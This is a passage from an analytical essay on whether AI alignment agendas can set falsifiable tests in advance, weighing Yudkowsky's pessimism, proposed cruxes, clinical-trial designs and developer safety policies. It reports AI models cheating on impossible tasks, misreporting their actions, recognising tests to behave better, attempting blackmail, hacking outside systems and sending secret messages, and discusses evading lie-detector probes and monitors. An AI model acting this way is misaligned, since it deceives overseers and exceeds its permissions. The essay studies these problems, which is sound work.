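The second repeats the test of open-ended research with blind judges. Agents work on the central questions of 20 unpublished alignment papers, and outside experts grade the agents' papers and the originals without knowing which is which. The agenda passes if at least eight of the agents' papers earn a "weak accept" or better by the end of 2027. The funder puts the chance of a pass at 60% if the agenda is sound and 30% if it isn't, so a pass raises confidence to 67% and a failure lowers it to 36%. These changes are small because a pass would mainly show that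 AI systems can do research, which many pessimists already expect.

The third tests a handover. The institute chooses five kinds of misbehaviour and keeps them secret. A company's automated researchers then align a model more capable than themselves, while its staff align a copy of the same model by their usual methods. The agenda passes if, by the end of June 2028, the automated researchers' version misbehaves no more often than the staff's version on at least four of the five. With estimates of 60% and 25%, a pass raises the funder's confidence to 71% and a failure lowers it to 35%. Supporters might complain that the institute could choose trivial or bizarre kinds of misbehaviour, so both sides should approve a longer list from which the institute draws the five at random. A critic who suspects that the new model will recognise the audit and behave well would have to say beforehand what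 evidence of this would invalidate the result.

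## The view that current methods cannot align advanced AI, judged by the same standard

Lakatos compared research programmes with their rivals. The main rival to scalable oversight, interpretability and automated research is the view that none of them will work in time. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky listed 43 arguments for the view in June 2022, and he and Soares presented it to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

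### What the pessimists would not give up

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers using today's techniques are not on course to align a powerful system on their first try, even by a loose standard. He would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

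This view's hard core combines two claims. One is that current training rewards behaviour without determining the goals behind it, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue different goals once it is far more capable. The other is that the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system will kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about goals by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, but humans still invented contraception. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since someone raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral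 will predictably come to agree. The difference between evolution and training weakens Yudkowsky's analogy. But people also abandon the morals they grew up with when their circumstances change, and Yudkowsky is worried about a large change of circumstances.

The protective belt includes the assumptions that an AI's motives will be alien, that its abilities will grow suddenly, that those abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, and that many of the worst problems will not appear in weaker systems. A pessimist could drop any of these and keep the core, though the practical advice might change. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, points out that slightly different stories of AI takeover call for substantively different research and policies.

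### The test that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky believes people would work out how to align AI within a century if they could start again after every disaster. But he thinks they will have to develop their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, then rely on those methods for systems that could. In their book, he and Soares call this the gap between "before" and "after".

Yudkowsky does not dismiss all experiments on today's models. He writes that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. In his account of useful research, researchers would foresee which problems will appear later, produce them early in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on advanced AI. He doubts they can do all this, but they can at least check whether solutions found on one generation of models work on the next.

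The argument therefore rules out only conclusive evidence. How much early tests can show depends on how many of the fatal problems appear early. Suppose there are ten such problems, and each has an independent 50% chance of appearing in a system weak enough to study. The chance that all ten appear is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. That rises to about 35% if each problem has a 90% chance of appearing. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about deception. He guesses, admittedly from ignorance, that if deception is a typical problem, about half of the others will first appear after it does. Researchers could improve on this guess by recording which problems are new in each generation of models and whether anyone had foreseen them.

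Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection with a story in which enslaved dragons will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues fairly reply that imaginary dragons are not evidence. But a middle stage helps only if its failures resemble the later ones. A misaligned system in that stage might also sabotage research on its successor, long before it could defeat anyone openly.

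### Predictions made before the event

The 2022 list contains few probabilities and almost no dates, so scoring it takes some judgement.

| Subject | What Yudkowsky expected | Did his rivals expect it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | They are too complicated to teach an AI on the first try, and its thoughts will be alien | Some doubted that AI could learn them |
| Pace | Abilities will probably grow fast, and many safety problems will then appear at about the same time | No, many expected gradual progress with smaller failures on the way |
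| Reward hacking | Training on people's ratings teaches a system to exploit their regular mistakes | Yes |
| Deception | A capable system can behave well in order to fool its developers | Largely, though they disagreed about how likely it was |

Critics count pessimists' doubts about whether AI could understand human values as a failed prediction, because models trained on human text discuss ethics fluently and usually behave well. Other researchers had doubts too. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, leading AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models this capable would be easy to make friendly.

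Defenders can cite a passage in the 2022 list where Yudkowsky argues that contact with reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad goals. On this account, a capable AI would understand human values whether or not it shared them. That is a fair reading, but it means a model's knowledge of ethics was never a test of the view. Its behaviour is a better test, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for how well a model of today's abilities should behave. John Wentworth, another critic of the field, did give a figure in *Alignment By Default* (2020), putting the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI at about 10%.

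The pessimists and their rivals differ most clearly in their predictions about the pace of AI progress, and so far the rivals have done better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's list described what many other researchers expected: no project would gain a vast lead, and there would be plenty of early evidence of misalignment, perhaps including smaller disasters, before any system could destroy the world. Models have in fact improved over many releases, and people have been able to study their failures. A pessimist can say that the sudden jump in ability is still to come. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a possible recent upward bend in AI progress as AI begins to speed up its own development. But unless pessimists name a date or a level of ability by which the jump should happen, their prediction can't be falsified.

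Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, has happened much as Yudkowsky warned. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso replies that there is far less of it than he expected and that each new model seems to do it less. A commenter answered that, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on 35% of impossible tasks even when the prompt asked it to say that they were impossible. Neither point does much to decide between the two camps, because both have treated reward hacking as a risk. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that models might exploit judges' errors, and Barnett and colleagues consider reward hacking one of the most plausible risks.

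Deception has also appeared in tests. There is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly because it recognised its tests, which fits Yudkowsky's warning. Garriga-Alonso thinks models mostly deceive when they infer that someone wants them to. In one of his examples, from Apollo Research, a model working as a trader made an illegal trade after its colleagues pressured it. Strong instructions for or against such behaviour moved its rate close to 100% or to zero. He adds that nobody has seen a model plan to take over the world in its written reasoning. A pessimist would expect a capable schemer to keep such plans out of there, but less capable models should sometimes reveal them.

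Yudkowsky also warned that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts would partly remove those thoughts and partly make them harder to detect. Garriga-Alonso cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie-detecting probe. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the probe kept working. This is evidence against the prediction that the model would mainly learn to hide its lies, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's warning, because "partly" is compatible with almost any result.

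### The charge that the view is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues, who write for the AI company Mechanize, object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They say that whenever new evidence seems to contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, the pair explain that their theory was always compatible with it, a method they compare to theology. Davies (2025), in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, similarly complains that the book presents no evidence that machines will become all-powerful. Lawfare notes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since 2022 although AI has changed greatly. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the dispute because, by their own account, their critics think their work will destroy the world.

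The view is falsifiable in principle. Yudkowsky writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", so the core would be false if developers used current methods to build an AI that could kill everyone and it reliably didn't. But it is hard to decide when an AI has reached that level, because a pessimist can always say that a harmless model was too weak to count. Yudkowsky's own examples could supply a threshold, such as a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. If outside testers found a model with that ability, and it caused no disaster over a period agreed beforehand, pessimists who had accepted the threshold would have to reconsider.

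The dispute over today's models is harder to settle. An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behaviour, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, and claims that they look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human. They are right that the list can't distinguish alien motives from badly copied human ones. But a powerful AI with a blackmailer's motives would be dangerous even if those motives were human.

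Yudkowsky and Soares also call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them repeatedly to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out the effect of training, since people know from long experience how rarely coworkers poison each other, and nobody has selected this coworker from thousands of versions for seeming generous. It is therefore reasonable to give a model's friendliness less weight, but not to ignore it. If seeing a model attempt blackmail raises the probability that it has alien drives, then testing for blackmail and finding none must lower that probability at least a little.

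The view does poorly on Lakatos's test so far. Rivals shared most of its confirmed predictions, and its most distinctive prediction, about pace, has not come true. Pessimists mainly respond to friendly models by saying that the friendliness is a role. This would add testable content if they said under what conditions a model of today's abilities should drop the role, and how often. As a source of predictions about existing models, the programme is degenerating. That doesn't make its core false, as Häggström's complaint about misuses of Popper shows. The optimists' belief that current methods will carry over to superhuman systems is just as untested.

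### People who changed their minds

Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He was persuaded by the evidence on honesty and reward hacking, and by the gradual pace of progress, which he thinks lets developers fail many times and learn from it. He invited criticism of his post, and one commenter said he had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and got invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. Garriga-Alonso tried the same request and got mixed results. He called this a reliability problem, but acknowledged that such inventions might be a kind of misaligned lie and said this changed his view a bit.

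David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made a larger change. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He told Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* that he had not worried about AI in 2012, but became worried after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in 2016. The win suggested to him that strategic skill could develop without wisdom. Language models reassured him because they absorb human literature before anyone trains them to pursue goals.

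In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models grasped what it means to be good. He admits that they still often try to deceive users, and that talking to them restored his confidence. Alfour objects that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that long conversations with them also shape the person's judgement. This is a serious objection, because someone who may have been influenced by the evidence is a poor judge of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* later put Dalrymple's estimate below 5%, in an introduction written by the AI model Claude Fable 5. It quotes him as saying that he can't transfer his evidence to other people. If so, the evidence may be a good reason for him to change his mind, but it gives others little basis for a judgement.

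In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3.38% to 17.42% over about a year. He had thought that intelligence might lead to moral goodness, but more intelligent systems had since hacked into outside databases and sent each other secret messages, while admitting that such actions were wrong. Robins calls this evidence fairly weak.

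Other researchers in Transformer's article are more cautious. Jan Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found basic oversight methods worked better than he expected, but thinks much will break down once models are very superhuman. Stuart Russell accepts that safe AI is possible, but doubts companies will build it without regulation, since he thinks they need to make their systems "millions of times safer".

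None of these four says that alignment is hopeless, and Leike shares Garriga-Alonso's view that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt agree with Yudkowsky that the hardest test has not yet happened. The good results since 2022 are therefore evidence mainly against the auxiliary hypotheses in Yudkowsky's protective belt, especially the sudden jump and the alien motives.

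### Whether the field selects for easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth gives a reason why published progress might mean little. He compares researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, Alice works on getting models to reveal what they know, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and gets more funding. The field keeps Bob and loses Alice without anyone acting dishonestly.

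The effect could be strong. Suppose half of all new projects tackle hard problems and half tackle easy ones, and that each year 10% of the hard projects and 60% of the easy ones produce a result. If funders renew only projects with results, hard projects make up 14% of those remaining after one year and less than 3% after two.

Wentworth concedes that, under this model, the easy problems might still be the right ones. He claims that they mostly aren't, but assumes this in the essay and leaves the arguments for it elsewhere. He also suggests that researchers flinch from hard problems and then rationalise this, and that anyone argued out of one rationalisation will find another. If this suggestion were used to answer critics, it would be as hard to refute as Adler's psychology, because any defence of a research direction could count as another rationalisation.

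Wentworth's claim about selection is testable. Independent judges could read old grant applications without knowing what happened next, and rate each project for how easily it would produce results and how much success would matter for aligning advanced AI. If importance predicted continued funding as well as ease did, the claim would be wrong. To test his stronger claim, the judges would have to check years later whether solutions to easy problems had helped with hard ones.

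There is already some evidence on both sides. Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders while that work was still producing papers, which someone in Bob's position would not do. But the team moved to problems with measurable proxies, and Wentworth could say that it had only found easier problems to work on. He sees more hope in physicists, who he says quickly find footholds on the hard problems. They should face the same test, since a foothold can also lead nowhere.

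### Two cruxes for pessimists

These cruxes are illustrations with invented numbers. They start with a pessimist who is 90% confident that current methods will fail on advanced AI.

| Part | Lasting fixes | Conduct in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Testers list 20 kinds of misbehaviour that developers have removed from current models, and look for them in the next two generations, trained by the same methods | Testers give four successive generations some familiar tasks and some unlike any in training |
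| Threshold | At most two of the 20 return | Success on the unfamiliar tasks rises, but the gap in misbehaviour between unfamiliar and familiar tasks grows by at least half |
| Date | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| Judge | An outside institute that keeps its scenarios secret | Two auditors, one chosen by each side, who have to agree |
| Consequence | 79% if the fixes last, 95% if they don't | 96% if the gap grows, 82% if it doesn't |

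The crux on lasting fixes comes from Yudkowsky's warning that a problem may return after a first patch. The pessimist gives the fixes a 30% chance of lasting if current methods will eventually fail and a 70% chance if those methods will work. The other crux tests Yudkowsky's claim that abilities carry over further than alignment. The pessimist puts the chance of a growing gap between the two at 60% if current methods will fail and 20% if they won't. If the fixes lasted and the gap didn't grow, and these results were independent, the pessimist's confidence that current methods will fail would drop from 90% to 66%.

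Yudkowsky might object that models will recognise the tests, so both sides should agree beforehand how much evidence of recognition would void a good result. He might also object that both generations will still be far below the dangerous level. The estimates already allow for this, which is why neither result changes the pessimist's view much. An optimist might object that testers can always invent a task strange enough to make a model misbehave, so the auditors should choose the kinds of unfamiliar task before testing the first generation and keep them the same for all four.

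## Whether alignment research can set its tests in advance

All the cruxes proposed so far assume that someone can write a fair test a year or more before running it. There are five reasons to doubt this. The field's concepts may be too unsettled to measure, models and benchmarks change faster than researchers can finish studies, and the systems that matter don't exist yet. A published threshold can also become a target, and the people who set and judge the tests often have a stake in the results. All five are at least partly true, but they cause different problems. An unsettled concept can make a result meaningless, a new model can make it out of date, and a judge with a stake in it can make it hard to trust.

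### Unsettled concepts

Anne Scheel, who led the comparison of registered reports with ordinary psychology papers, wrote *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* with three colleagues in 2021. They argued that a test is informative only if researchers have first defined their concepts, found valid measures of them, and worked out roughly when an effect should appear. If psychologists skip these steps, they learn little from a failed prediction, because any of the steps could be at fault. Scheel and her colleagues recommended more descriptive and exploratory research before formal tests.

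Alignment researchers also lack examples of deception that they can confidently label as strategic. But scientists can often measure something before they agree on what it is. Instrument makers built useful thermometers more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat, partly by checking them against fixed points such as melting ice.

Alignment researchers can test a narrow behaviour and leave the wider concept for later. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. According to a news report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, "deceptive" here meant that the model wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Researchers can use a log of the model's actions to show that its account is false, without deciding whether it meant to deceive.

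Researchers can also find out whether a concept is ready before they test anything with it. Suppose two judges read the same 100 transcripts, each labels ten as deceptive, and they give the same label to 90. That sounds good, but judges who picked ten transcripts each at random would agree on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

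where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only five of the ten transcripts on each judge's list are also on the other's. A plan could require a kappa of 0.8 on practice transcripts before any test of "deception" counts. Good agreement wouldn't prove that the judges were right, since they could share a mistake, but poor agreement would show that the concept wasn't ready.

### Models that change faster than studies

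Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the median lead at the frontier at about seven weeks. A study that takes six months will therefore often report on a model that others have overtaken. Tests go out of date too. About 14 months after Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, models had solved nearly all of it, so it could no longer distinguish between the best ones. Anyone who had planned in 2025 to compare models on it in 2028 would have needed a new test.

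Vaccaro warns that companies may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. She therefore asks users of her template to record the date of access and, for open models, a code that identifies the exact file.

Researchers can deal with much of this by specifying a rule for choosing the model. A plan could specify "the highest-ranked model from each of three companies on 1 March 2028" and name the ranking, rather than name a product that may be obsolete by then. It could also set how an institute will write new test questions, and how hard they must be for a reference model, without setting the questions themselves. Many claims about methods can be tested without the newest model, and open models remain available for years.

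The fast turnover of models even helps researchers test claims that a finding will transfer to later models. A researcher who predicts how a probe will perform on the next generation may have the answer within months, whereas Copernicans waited almost three centuries for someone to measure the stellar parallax their theory predicted.

A perfect score is harder to interpret in alignment than in mathematics. If a model solves every problem in a mathematics test, it has probably learned to solve such problems, unless it has seen the answers. But a model that never misbehaves in an alignment test may be well aligned, or it may have recognised the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Testers should therefore state in advance what they will do after a perfect score, such as writing less recognisable scenarios and repeating the test before anyone claims success.

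### Systems that do not exist yet

No current test can include a superhuman system, and Yudkowsky argues that the first real test may be unrepeatable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team generally wants researchers to test their ideas on current models, but accepts that the best available tests are sometimes extremely limited. It thinks researchers should usually wait until models are more capable before studying such problems. This advice is sensible, but supporters of an agenda in this position should tell funders that it can't yet fail a test.

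However, predictions about each new generation of models can build up a record. If a method has transferred n times in a row, and people had no view beforehand about how often it would, a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives

P(it transfers next time) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of success with the next generation of models at 80% after three successes in a row and 92% after ten. The rule assumes that the next generation is the same kind of case as the earlier ones, and a pessimist denies this about the first system able to defeat its overseers. The record is therefore good evidence about next year's models but much weaker evidence about that system.

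We can learn more from failed tests than from successful ones. If auditors can't find a planted goal in a small model that isn't hiding it, they are unlikely to find one that a superhuman model is hiding. There are exceptions, because some methods only work with capable models, which is why debate in ordinary language was impractical in 2018. Supporters who expect their method to be an exception should say before the test which ability models lack and when they expect models to have it.

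Researchers can also check alignment tests against past incidents. OpenAI's training guidelines, which Zvi outlines, list "backtesting" as one way to measure alignment. The term generally means checking whether a method would have predicted something that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute could run the alignment tests that existed in June on the same models and see whether any would have given a warning. Repeating this for many incidents would show developers how well their tests predict trouble in real use. The tests would have to predate each incident, since it is easy to write a test that detects a known one.

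### Thresholds that become targets

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. Developers may also end up training later models on text that includes a published test, so that those models can reproduce the answers or recognise the questions.

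Some thresholds are especially easy to meet without fixing the problem they are meant to detect. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set "blocking thresholds" for such recognition. If a developer measures recognition by how often a model mentions being tested, training could lower that figure without changing whether the model recognises tests.

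Repeated attempts can defeat a threshold even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer may release a model that misbehaves in at most 3 of 300 trials. A model with a true misbehaviour rate of 2%, twice what the rule is meant to allow, passes about 15% of the time. If the developer trains ten versions that are all this bad and tests each on new scenarios, then

P(at least one version passes) = 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

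The remedy is to publish the standard, keep the questions secret, and limit and report the number of attempts. After a test, the institute can release the questions for critics to examine, but then it has to write new ones, which costs money. Critics also can't object to a bad question until it is released.

Tuning a method to pass a test is a problem only to the extent that what the test measures differs from what people want. For example, it would be fine for a developer to tune its models until they stopped sabotaging real work, provided that the sabotage had stopped and hadn't just become harder to see.

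### Judges with a stake

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and each can veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. All of them work for the company whose model they may delay. The managers in charge of a run are also held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. That gives them a reason to be careful, but perhaps also to classify fewer events as incidents.

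People outside the companies have interests too. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a well-known pessimist's reputation may suffer if current methods work. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake would leave few people who understood the subject.

Other fields let interested parties run tests but leave them fewer decisions to make after the results are in. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs, but they have to say beforehand which main outcome they will measure, and the doctors who record it often don't know which patients received the drug. Some of OpenAI's proposed rules also leave little room for judgement. One would automatically pause a training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. A funder and researchers could similarly agree that part of a grant will lapse if the researchers miss a target, unless an outside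 panel votes to continue it.

### Lessons from clinical trials and DARPA

Medicine shows that a whole field can set its tests in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. Medical researchers also work under time pressure, because patients may die while a trial is running.

Researchers can change an adaptive trial while it is running, but only under rules they set beforehand. If they look at the results five times and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. One common rule, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, keeps that chance at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the first requires a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, and the last requires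 one that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Usually an independent committee looks at these results and the researchers don't see them. A trial may also have a futility rule, which stops it when success has become too unlikely.

The British RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments shows how researchers can set tests in advance when circumstances change quickly. From March 2020, it compared several treatments with usual care under a single protocol, and the organisers could add or drop treatments during the trial. In about three months, it found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third and that hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths. Dexamethasone then became part of usual care, so later treatments had to help patients who were often already receiving it. The trial compared patients given each later treatment with usual-care patients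 who had joined over the same period.

Alignment researchers could adopt most of this design. They could use a standing protocol to compare methods on each new generation of models, drop those that fail, and compare the rest with whatever simple method developers now use. But testing is easier in medicine because death is a clear outcome and the patients in a trial closely resemble many of the patients who will later take the drug. In alignment, a model may behave differently once testing ends, and the models that matter most will differ from the ones tested.

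DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sets tests for projects that try to build something new. It still uses a list of questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s. One is what the "mid-term and final exams" will be to check for success. In 2004, for example, DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. Five vehicles finished the next year's race, which was of similar length.

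DARPA's first driverless-vehicle race was a useful test because nobody could claim to have passed it, and the second race showed how much the vehicles had improved. Still, anyone who had given up on driverless vehicles after the first race would have been wrong. Alignment agendas can set intermediate tests of this kind, but they can't safely run a final test, whereas DARPA could let a vehicle crash in the desert.

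### What developers have written down

AI companies already publish safety plans, which can be judged as tests partly by whether they name a result that would count against a method and by how easily the company can change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that such policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if a company's safeguards are inadequate, and that companies may update the policies as they learn more.

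Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety states the assumptions behind its plans. One is that AI won't suddenly become far more capable without a matching increase in computing power or research effort. This assumption could turn out to be false, and it matters because tests on weaker models are a poor guide to stronger ones if abilities jump. But a jump would undermine many methods at once without showing which was at fault. The paper also describes a research strategy, which the company could change without breaking a promise.

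Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap accompanies the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic presents its contents as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as binding commitments. Outsiders can notice when it misses a goal, which is an advantage, but a missed goal may show only that the work is late. To test a method, Anthropic would have to state what result should make it stop relying on that method. The company can also revise even its central commitments, since the new policy dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It now need not pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

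OpenAI has written most directly about evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, to training. The company wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to change.

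Those guidelines come closer than the other two documents to naming a result with consequences, because a model that recognises tests too often would be blocked. But The Indian Express gives no figure for the threshold, and the consequence applies to a training run, so developers could fix the problem and start again without concluding that a method has failed. The guidelines also include "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and ask why. OpenAI could use these to record in advance which method each kind of failure would discredit.

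Whether an alignment method passes a test depends on what counts as a failure. Zvi wants a misaligned attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This matters for judging methods because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, each meant to limit the damage if another fails. If a sandbox stops a model from escaping, the containment has worked but the alignment training has not. A developer that records only actual harm would count this as a success for both.

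OpenAI can also easily revise its documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company will update it as its processes and legal duties change. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its main safety framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards, and a rule from 2023 may well have needed revision. But people will wonder about a threshold that changes just as a model reaches it. A company could reassure them by publishing what both the old and new rules would require.

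The company later proposed limits on AI capabilities themselves. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. The limits would rest largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Unlike a set of 50 problems, this measure gives a fine-grained score that can keep improving after models have solved every problem in a benchmark.

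OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal would help set when developers have to produce their evidence. It is less specific about what evidence should be enough, although OpenAI suggests that at the first limit the criteria should focus on how well people can monitor the model.

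### Method, transfer and agenda claims

Researchers can nearly always set a test for a method claim in advance, because the models exist, the experiment usually takes weeks or months, and outsiders can repeat it. The main difficulty is unsettled concepts, which researchers can often avoid by defining their terms narrowly. Google DeepMind's team mentions a clear example, the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. If the claim is true, removing this direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse, and researchers can write down that prediction before running the experiment.

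Transfer claims can be tested one step at a time. For example, the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes the claim that the error rate, which is at most ε′ after training, will stay below a limit ε while people use the system.

Suppose ε′ is 0.5% and ε is 1%, and an outside judge checks 2,000 random decisions a month. If nothing has changed, the judge would find about ten errors on average. A rule to stop at 20 errors would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months and would detect a rise to 1.5% about 98% of the time. It would detect a rise to 1% only about half the time, so the developer might prefer a larger sample. The rule works only if the judge can recognise an error, which debate is supposed to make possible. The sample should therefore include some decisions whose correct answers are already known.

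No single test can refute an agenda's claims, because success depends on unknown systems and an unknown deadline, but people can still agree in advance on when to reduce their support. A funder might adapt the futility rules used in medical trials. Suppose an agenda's supporters name ten dated tests, say that a sound agenda has an 80% chance of passing each one, and agree that fewer than seven passes would be a failure. The funder would then halve the budget if, halfway through, the chance of reaching seven had fallen below 50%.

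| Passes in the first five tests | Chance of reaching seven, if the agenda is sound | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Continues |
| 4 | 94% | Continues |
| 3 | 74% | Continues |
| 2 | 33% | Halved |
| 0 or 1 | 0% | Halved |

If the tests are independent, a sound agenda has about a 6% chance of losing half its budget this way, compared with about 84% for an unsound one that passes each test 30% of the time. The tests would rarely be independent, so a real rule would make more mistakes. Supporters might fairly ask for a chance to win the money back, but they would have agreed to the rule before knowing the results.

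### Workable forms

**Sealed predictions** let researchers prove after a test what they predicted before it, without revealing the prediction early enough for anyone to work towards it. The researcher writes the prediction in a file, adds a long string of random characters, and runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code. She publishes the code straight away and the file after the test. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the codes match, because changing even a comma would give a different code. The random characters stop people from working out a short prediction early by hashing likely guesses.

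A dishonest researcher could seal many predictions and open only the one that came true. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 files would cover every possible set of answers. A registry should therefore list each researcher's sealed files and publish all of them on a fixed date. Sealing works for predictions and test questions, but not for the consequences of a result, because the people bound by those consequences have to see and accept them.

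Thresholds set relative to a baseline stay useful as models improve. A target of misbehaving in fewer than 5% of scenarios may be impossible for one generation of models and trivial for the next, whereas a target of halving the misbehaviour that remains after ordinary training requires an improvement in both. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor in a similar way. However, small rates take many trials to compare. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 200 trials for each method. A fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140, and one from 0.4% to 0.2% takes about 11,700. A plan should state how the number of trials will grow, and at what rate the remaining misbehaviour will be too rare to justify the comparison.

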